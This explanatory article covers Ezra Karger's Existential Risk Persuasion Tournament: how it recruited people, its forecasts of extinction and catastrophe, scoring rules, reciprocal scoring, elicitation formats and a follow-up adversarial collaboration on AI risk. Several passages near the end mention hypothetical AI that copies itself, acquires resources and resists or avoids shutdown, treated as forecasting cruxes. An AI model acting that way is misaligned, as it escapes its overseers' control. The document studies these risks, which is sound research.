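# Ezra Karger on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the design of forecasting research

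## Karger, the tournament and its forecasts

Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast and how better forecasts might improve decisions. He leads the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From June to October 2022 they ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated the chance that humanity would die out, or lose a large part of its population, by various dates up to 2100. About half of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical, questions. The others were experts on artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risk in general. After months of debate, the two groups' forecasts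 still differed widely, most of all on AI.

Karger explained the study's design, and what he would now change in it, on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published the transcript as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger entered forecasting as one of Tetlock's research subjects. While working as a consultant after college, he joined the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a US government programme that tested whether pooling the public's forecasts could improve their accuracy. By his own account, he was not very good at first and had little sense of how a 5% chance differed from a 10% chance. He improved with practice and became a superforecaster, and around 2018 or 2019 he and Tetlock began to do research together.

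In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of the risks to humanity, and a number of people were claiming to have predicted the COVID-19 pandemic. Karger and Tetlock could not find a systematic survey of what many people thought about such risks. They found a quick poll of conference attendees, a few papers on single risks, and scattered numbers in think-tank reports, op-eds and blogs. Many people cited Ord's table, but it gave only one person's estimates and covered several fields in which he was not a specialist.

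Karger argues for better forecasts partly because legislators who hold hearings on AI or biological weapons already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly ever state the probability they are starting from. With a published set of numbers, a reader can at least say "I am much more worried than these people" and explain why. Karger's model is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, so that anyone can see how beliefs have changed. An earlier proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also called for a new generation of forecasting tournaments on these threats, with strict accountability for short-term accuracy. He does not think forecasting is the only way to approach such questions.

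### Recruitment, questions and stages

The organisers recruited experts by writing to existential-risk groups, university departments and company laboratories, asking their own contacts to spread the word, and advertising on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers wanted the mix of experts to roughly match the mix of questions, which is why AI specialists were the largest group.

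The final count was 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, the figures Bridget Williams gives, writing with the institute on biological risk. One institute post reverses the two numbers, but the institute's full report lists 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risk in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate, for a total of 80.

Writing the questions took about six months, mostly because of definitions. Karger found that "risk from AI" in the existing literature could mean anything from people being annoyed by it to human extinction, so two authors who gave different numbers might not disagree. The organisers wrote about three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. In the tournament's questions, extinction meant that humanity dies out by a stated date, and catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the world's population dies within a five-year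 period by that date. Both definitions count only deaths, so the questions cover less than the word "existential" in the title. If machines or a dictatorship took permanent control of a living human population, Ord would call that an existential catastrophe, but it would meet neither definition.

Every participant had to answer the questions on extinction and catastrophe, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and could answer more. A few answered all of them. The economist Matt Clancy, who drew on the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions in all.

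The forecasting itself went through four stages:

1. Each person gave forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined a team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their numbers after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone argued and revised again.
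4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made its last changes.

Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and they produced more than five million words. They made their first forecasts independently so that comparison with later ones would show whether contact with the other camp had changed their estimates. This did not work for the shorter-run questions because too few people gave an initial forecast on any one of them, which Karger calls a flaw of the project. The organisers also offered payment for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning, and they asked members of the public some of the same questions in a separate survey.

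### The forecasts for 2100

The experts' overall numbers are medians, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* made clear in July 2023, although Karger calls them averages in the interview. Half of the group gave a higher number and half a lower one, so a handful of extreme answers cannot pull the median up. For a single risk, "experts" means the specialists in that risk. The table shows the final forecasts and two measures of the gap between the groups.

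| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | about 2 | 11 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | about 2% | about 6 | about 10 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 | 2.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | about 7 | 0.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 1 | about 0 |

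Even the lower forecasts are high, and Karger himself remarked that 1% is a large probability for everyone being dead by 2100. He added that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. The experts' figure is roughly in line with earlier surveys of experts. Nobody had asked superforecasters this question before, and their figure is at the low end of the published range.

The rows need not add up, because medians of separate questions rarely do. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes total less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Some rows also rest on very few people, such as the experts' nuclear figure, which comes from about a dozen specialists.

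The numbers differ from Ord's in ranking as well as size. Ord put the existential risk over the next century at about 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. The superforecasters reversed that order. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement calculated that they thought extinction by nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen. The nuclear experts' estimate of about 0.5% was well above Ord's, although existential risk is a broader category than extinction and should, if anything, have the higher number.

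The last row of the table is evidence against one simple explanation for the experts' much greater worry, which is that they overstate every risk. Karger went into the project thinking he might see this pattern, which could arise because experts have less practice than superforecasters with small probabilities. But the two groups gave virtually the same tiny number for extinction from natural causes, which include asteroid impacts and solar flares. If the experts generally inflated small risks, their number should have been higher there as well.

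The argument leaves open the possibility that the experts give sound estimates where a known rate exists but overestimate risks where none does. The geological record gives a rate for asteroid impacts that either group can look up, but nothing comparable exists for AI or nuclear extinction. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which counts against the argument because it suggests that a general outlook shaped their estimates. Karger interprets this pattern as a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, and he notes that one cause may raise several risks, since better AI could make biological weapons easier to build. He concedes that the data cannot distinguish a well-founded belief in linked risks from plain optimism or pessimism.

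The groups were closer on the pace of AI itself. All of these forecasts date from 2022, and participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, to exist by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. They expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. These differences in timing alone are unlikely to explain the eightfold difference in the groups' estimates of extinction risk, because even the superforecasters' date of 2060 leaves four decades before 2100 in which an advanced AI system could do harm.

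Economic growth divided them much more sharply. The AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance. Karger considers this difference key to their disagreement about risk. Two people can expect the same AI systems but disagree about whether firms and governments will adopt them within a few years, causing rapid growth, or whether regulation and ordinary delays will spread the change over decades. Someone who expects rapid growth has more reason to fear that the change will happen too fast to control.

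The last two columns of the table give different impressions of how far apart the groups were. The experts' estimate for extinction from AI is eight times the superforecasters', but the gap is only 2.6 percentage points. For catastrophe from AI, the ratio is smaller, about six, but the gap in percentage points is nearly four times as wide.

Which measure matters depends on how the forecast will be used. Expected loss is probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so it rises and falls in proportion to the probability. With eight billion lives at stake, 3% means 240 million expected deaths and 0.38% means about 30 million. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save 24 million lives in expectation on the first figure and 3 million on the second, and the two groups could easily disagree about whether it was worth its cost. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are ten points apart, the same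 gap as for catastrophe from AI, but the expected loss is only a fifth higher at 60% than at 50%.

Percentage points matter more to someone with a fixed limit. Suppose a government wants the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. It has to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' 12% is right, but has already met its target if the superforecasters' 2% is right. Karger declined to choose between the measures for his readers. This seems right, although people will cite both "the experts were eight times as worried" and "the groups differed by under three points" as summaries of the same result.

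### Who took part, and whom they represent

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people who had heard about the project and were willing to give it four months. They do not represent AI researchers or nuclear scholars at large. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank extinction among the most pressing problems. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to the institute's report, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Karger adds that the experts were perhaps younger than the word "expert" suggests.

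In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger argued that selection may have left him with experts who were less worried than their peers and superforecasters who were more worried than theirs. The most worried experts may have thought their time better spent on reducing the risks than on some 50 hours of forecasting. If so, the sample understates how worried experts are. Karger gives this possibility limited weight because his experts' answers resemble those in earlier surveys, but those surveys also relied on willing respondents, so the resemblance is not much of a check. Three superforecasters told him during recruitment that they thought the experts were simply wrong and that they would not enjoy the exercise themselves. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

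Both of Karger's effects would make the true gap between the groups wider than the one in the table, while the tie to effective altruism would make it narrower. Nobody has measured any of these effects. People who study extinction for a living are also likely to be both better informed about it and more alarmed by it to begin with, and counting meetups cannot separate the influence of their knowledge from that of their prior alarm.

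One reader of the institute's announcement suggested a subtler kind of selection. Arguing about probabilities for months, apparently unpaid, is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but an odd thing for a working scientist to agree to. The scientists who agreed may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which may also make them receptive to arguments that AI could end humanity. The reader proposed testing this by asking academics who work on unrelated subjects to make the same long commitment, and seeing whether those who accept also give high estimates of the risk. The high dropout rate among the experts is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't prove it.

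Outside reviewers raised the same point. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) three days later. In its summary, it raised concerns about the choice of experts, the effect of showing participants other people's earlier forecasts, possible bias from dropout, and confidence intervals that failed to capture the uncertainty. The last concern matters because the report's intervals show how precisely the study estimated a group's median answer, and an interval can be narrow even when every member of the group is deeply unsure.

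A peer-reviewed journal later published the paper as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The central finding remained that specialists were the more pessimistic group, especially about AI in the long run. The Unjournal used the language model Claude to compare the two versions. The resulting *Deep Analysis*, which nobody has verified, reports that the journal version leaves the account of how the organisers chose experts unchanged and adds no new statistical inference.

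Karger does not settle the disagreement by choosing a figure midway between the two groups' forecasts. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but on questions that resolved within a year or two. Experts know the frontier of a fast-moving field, which may count for more when the world is changing quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the shorter-run questions that have since resolved. The true risk may still lie outside the range between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, since both groups could be too high or both too low.

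If Karger ran the study again, he would ask fewer questions. Most participants did not answer them all, and he thinks a single topic, or a short general list, would have produced better discussion. At least one superforecaster complained afterwards that having 59 questions left too little argument about each. He would also use a stated rule to define a population of, say, 2,000 people, sample from it, and report how those who took part compare with the rest. He points to Katja Grace's surveys at the research group AI Impacts, which start from a list of computer science authors, so readers know which population the answers come from. That would improve on a call for volunteers, but it would not end self-selection. Only about 17% of the researchers Grace's team approached in 2022 replied, and those with strong views about AI may well have been the most likely to reply.

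## How to ask for probabilities of rare and distant events

Even with a better sample of experts, the organisers would have faced two problems. Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2100 for having been right, and promising ten dollars at that date gives no one a reason to think hard now. Rare events also almost never occur, so even an organiser who could wait for the outcomes would learn little about which forecasts were good.

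### Scoring rules and rare events

For ordinary questions, the standard solution is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The best-known one uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and reports r. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − r)². Otherwise the score is r². The expected score is therefore

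q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The reported probability r does not affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when r equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.30 from saying 100%. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, which would reward exaggeration.

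This argument assumes that people care only about their average score. Many people are loss-averse: a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. Under a quadratic rule like this one, they report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, so their numbers for rare events are too high. Offerman and Palley study this distortion in *Lossed in Translation* and correct for it by shrinking the negative payoffs.

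A more basic difficulty is that the penalty for misreporting, (r − q)², is tiny when both numbers are small. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 0.01% for an event that does not happen. The first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.00000001. If the organisers paid each forecaster $100 minus $100 times the score, the payments would differ by about one cent, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of 100. A logarithmic score, another proper rule, would separate the two forecasts by about 4.6 points if the event happened, but by only about 0.01 if it did not.

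Testing a forecast of a rare event takes a great many similar events. If each of 300 independent events had a 1% chance, the probability that none of them would occur is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so a 1% forecast begins to look implausible only after about 300 such events have failed to occur. Testing a forecast of 0.01% in the same way would take about 30,000. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 ordinary questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. Human extinction by 2100 offers only one observation, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

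The tournament's short-run questions had a milder form of the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. The rule would have scored worse if some of those events had occurred.

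Prediction markets, where traders stake their own money, also have trouble with rare and distant events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) cites Page and Clemen's finding that traders pay too much for long shots, and that the error grows with the time left until the question resolves. Extinction is a long shot, and questions about it take decades to resolve. The finding is about market prices and may not apply to people who simply state a number, but it gives some reason to suspect that forecasts of remote dangers are too high.

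### Paying people to predict one another

For the short-run questions, the organisers held back part of their grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For the long-run questions, they asked each participant for their own belief and for separate predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They paid nothing for the participant's own belief, but rewarded predictions of the two groups' answers for accuracy.

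A score that compares a forecast with other people's answers instead of with the outcome is called an intersubjective metric. The headline results all come from the unpaid beliefs. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explains that earlier surveys had also just asked experts what they thought, so the unpaid beliefs can be compared with those surveys' results.

The organisers had in mind a version called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a group chosen for its accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using Schelling points, which are answers people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose them. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer anyone can find.

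Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on any of several answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because anyone who departs from the shared answer loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will arrive at the same figure, the others can win only by doing it too, so the answers that take less work are no longer stable.

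The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers they would soon know. They recruited 1,479 people through the survey platform Prolific and kept 1,284 after removing those who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave logically impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. For each, they gave a middle estimate and four other points describing their uncertainty. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions and offered five $100 prizes in each. They separately asked 17 superforecasters the same questions.

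| Group | People | Basis for winning a prize | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Proper scoring rule | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

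Errors are measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors, and a more negative number means a more accurate forecast. On the middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did about as well as the proper scoring rule (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. Across all five points, reciprocal scoring was somewhat worse than the proper rule (p = 0.03) but still better than no incentive. The result for the middle estimate does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because with a standard error of 0.05 in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of about 0.1, which is more than half of the benefit of paying people for accuracy.

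Karger and colleagues then applied the method to questions that nobody can resolve. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans COVID-19 would kill under eleven separate policies and two combinations of them. The researchers told them to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately. Without that instruction, a forecaster might expect more deaths under a mask mandate simply because governments impose mandates when deaths are rising. Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight. This is weaker support for the method than the randomised experiment provided, since the true effect of each policy can only be estimated.

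### The problem of shared error

One objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing a group's mistakes as well as its knowledge. The paper's mathematical model shows how this could happen. Each forecaster receives a private signal about the truth and cares both about being right and about being close to the average forecast. The best strategy is to report one's signal honestly, and the average report then comes close to the truth because the model assumes that errors in the signals cancel out across people. If every signal were too high by the same amount, everyone would still report honestly and earn just as much, but the average would be too high by that amount.

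Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, pressed Karger on this, and he answered that it depends on whose forecasts people must predict. A sensible person asked to guess what a random New Yorker would say about a complicated question might answer 50%, whatever the truth, but would have a reason to work out the right answer if asked what accurate forecasters would say. Karger and colleagues make the same argument in the paper, noting that superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions.

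That is a good defence for questions about next month's oil price. In the experiment, the target group was more accurate than everyone else, as the last row of the table shows. But nobody has a record of forecasting extinction that could justify the choice of target. The tournament used two target groups that disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction from AI, so a participant could earn money for predicting a high number from one and a low number from the other. The payments could show who understood each group, but not which group was right.

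Private knowledge is also a problem, because a forecaster who knows something the target group doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. The paper's remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. The remedy works less well for specialist knowledge. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the whole team will miss the information 95% of the time, and an expert on a fast-moving technology may know many such things.

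The Forecasting Research Institute reported that tournament participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had proposed this intersubjective skill as a substitute for slow feedback about accuracy, so the result might seem to support the lower estimates.

A more mundane explanation is that people often use their own opinion as a guide to what others think. In a group where most people give low estimates, someone who also gives a low estimate will predict the group well without any special insight, while someone with a high estimate will tend to guess too high. Karger and colleagues note in the 2025 journal version that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate other people's forecasts. But those participants could still be right about AI. On the questions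 that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so those results don't support the lower estimates either.

### What the public said, and what changed its answers

In elicitation, the way people are asked for their probabilities, the wording and the answer scale can matter far more than payment, as the organisers discovered when they surveyed the public. They put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited online. The median answer was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. Karger first wondered whether the organisers had learned anything by asking the specialists.

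The organisers then asked people from the same sample the question in a different form. They first showed them reference probabilities for familiar or rare events. A fair coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and a random newborn has about a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. Respondents then answered by filling in X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

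The AI figure fell by a factor of 600,000 without any argument about AI between the two answers. That is a drop from 160 million expected deaths to about 270.

One reading is that the first answers were careless and the examples corrected them. People rarely deal with probabilities below 1%, so when asked for a percentage they may say 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

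The other reading is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. On this reading, people gave tiny probabilities because the list showed them tiny probabilities. The organisers looked into this by removing the smallest probabilities from the list in a follow-up survey, and several respondents chose the lowest number left. Those people apparently meant that extinction from AI was at least as unlikely as anything on the list, so their forecast depended on how low the list went. Karger says he is not sure how to interpret their answers.

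The survey also made two changes at once, showing respondents the examples and asking for odds instead of percentages. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought that odds alone would lower the answers, because people associate "1 in a million" with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test in which one group would see the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another would see only common events as odds, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. Lower answers from the first group would suggest anchoring on the examples, while lower answers from the second would suggest that the odds format was responsible.

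Nobody had tried the new format on the superforecasters or the experts when Karger gave the interview. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Both groups' forecasts for natural causes showed that they could use very small numbers. But even a shift a thousandth the size of the public's would cut the experts' 3% to about 0.005%. The tournament's headline numbers therefore depend to an unknown degree on a choice of format that, Karger admits, the study "largely papered over".

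### Testing the methods on known frequencies

Karger suggests practising on rare events whose frequency is already known, and he demonstrated this with Rodriguez. He asked how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then said that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that lightning kills few people nowadays and that dangerous allergies to stings are probably more common, and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and the second by a factor of about 1.4.

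Here the reference probability raised the estimate, whereas the examples in the public survey lowered estimates. The sting example also has a known answer, so Karger could tell that the change was an improvement. He added that one success doesn't show that reference probabilities help on average. It is also unclear whether the benefit would carry over to extinction. Lightning and bee stings are similar enough for a person to compare their causes, as Rodriguez did. Knowing how often lightning kills gives a person a feel for how small 1 in 300,000 is, but no information about what an advanced AI system might do.

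Such questions get round the shortage of outcomes. Any one person is very unlikely to die by lightning, but population records give a good estimate of the rate. Researchers can therefore ask randomly chosen groups the same question in different ways and see which way produces the most accurate answers. They can vary the scale, the examples, or whether people answer at once or think first. Karger would then move in steps towards harder cases. For instance, the chance that a random person will die by lightning in fifty years' time still has a base rate, but changes in technology make that rate a less reliable guide.

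Pavel Atanasov, who co-wrote *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, leads a large experiment of this kind with the institute. By September 2024 the team had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said then that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but he did not say which, and he did not know whether the pattern would last. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the tournament's resolved questions, some time after July 2025, it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming work. Karger hopes to take any successful methods back to the original participants and see whether their forecasts change. Until then, he suggests that anyone using the tournament's numbers in a model widen the range of uncertainty to allow for how the organisers asked the questions.

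## Why argument did not close the gap on AI risk

The tournament's organisers offered prizes for written rationales that teammates found useful, and participants had four months to discuss the questions. The experts' median forecast of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from about 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from about 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

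Karger gives even this modest convergence little weight. Participants had read their teammates' forecasts, so ten people who moved in the same direction are not ten independent cases of persuasion. News about AI between June and October could also have changed forecasts, regardless of the debate. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, which can shift a median without anyone changing their mind. If five experts give 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, the median is 6%, but it falls to 3% if the two most worried leave.

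*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes several people who thought the debate had been too thin to persuade anyone. Damien Laird wrote that team members posted fewer comments as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

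### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute ran a follow-up study in April and May 2023, partly to answer these critics. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. The organisers began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched more widely. Because they chose people for their opinions, the gap between the two groups is not an estimate of the gap in any wider population.

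The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks they also met an opponent by video, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

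| Study and outcome by 2100 | More worried side | Less worried side | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: extinction from AI | 6% to 3% | 0.5% to 0.38% | 5.5 to 2.6 | 12 to 8 |
| Collaboration: existential catastrophe from AI | 25% to 20% | 0.10% to 0.12% | 24.9 to 19.9 | 250 to 167 |

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger compares the collaboration's opening medians with 6% and 1%, which he gives as the tournament's figures for AI. Those figures are actually the tournament's final medians for extinction from any cause.

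Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk just after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. One sceptic doubled a forecast only because most other people's were higher. The overall change was small, and the arguments therefore explain only part of it.

Karger gives four possible explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, and a general difference in worldview. He rejects poor engagement because when Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end of the project for the best three arguments on each side, the two sides' lists largely matched. Sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and resist being switched off, and concerned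 participants could explain why killing every human is hard. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Karger accepts that critics can always ask for better engagement, but he wants to know how much would be enough. If people still disagree after 50 to 100 hours, he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would bring agreement. That reply applies better to the sceptics than to the concerned participants, most of whom spent far less than 50 hours. The sceptics also had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The project is therefore fairly good evidence against the idea that superforecasters had never heard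 the arguments properly, but weaker evidence against the idea that experts spend too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

### What evidence would change their minds

Karger was saddest to find little support for the idea that the disagreement came from different short-run expectations, because events would soon have settled such a disagreement. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast on the larger question. The organisers picked 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Participants estimated the chance of each event, nearly always by 2030, and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated each person's forecast of catastrophe if the event did not happen, since the two cases must average out to the person's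 present forecast.

One crux was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar body would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would then raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To keep the average at 0.1%, the forecast without such a finding has to be about 0.091%. The expected size of the change is therefore

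0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 0.018 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure the value of information on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If q is the present forecast and p is the forecast after learning the answer, the information gained is

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The value of a crux is the average of D over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. Their worked example is a forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux a 35% chance, and who would move to 28% on the catastrophe if the crux happened and 15.7% if it did not. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 0.0045, the value they report. That is about 2% of the value of learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen.

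For the sceptic above, the same formula gives about 0.00006, which is also about 2% of the most this person could learn. The crux looks negligible in percentage points because someone at 0.1% has very little uncertainty to remove. This sceptic is a composite of several medians. When Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value for each real sceptic, the median was 0.9% of the maximum, still the second-highest share for any crux.

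Resolving the METR question would also do the most to bring the two sides together. The middle pair were a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers made the finding, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30.3. If they did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues gave the finding a 22% chance, a compromise between the sceptic's 15% and the concerned participant's 31.5%. Weighting the two outcomes by that chance gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, so the best short-run crux would close the gap by about one point. They report 1.2 points, apparently because they applied a 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale to the gap in points.

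Even that one point depends on whose probability one uses. With the sceptic's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. With the concerned participant's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, because nobody can consistently expect their own forecast to fall on average. The same logic applies to sceptics. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%. One sceptic broke this rule on a call by guessing that events in the next seven years had an even chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then decided that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

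The next table gives each group's median answers for some of the cruxes. At the start of the project, the groups' median probabilities of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
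| Testers find that AI can sustain itself | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's superforecasters reach a median of 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election by itself | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
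| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

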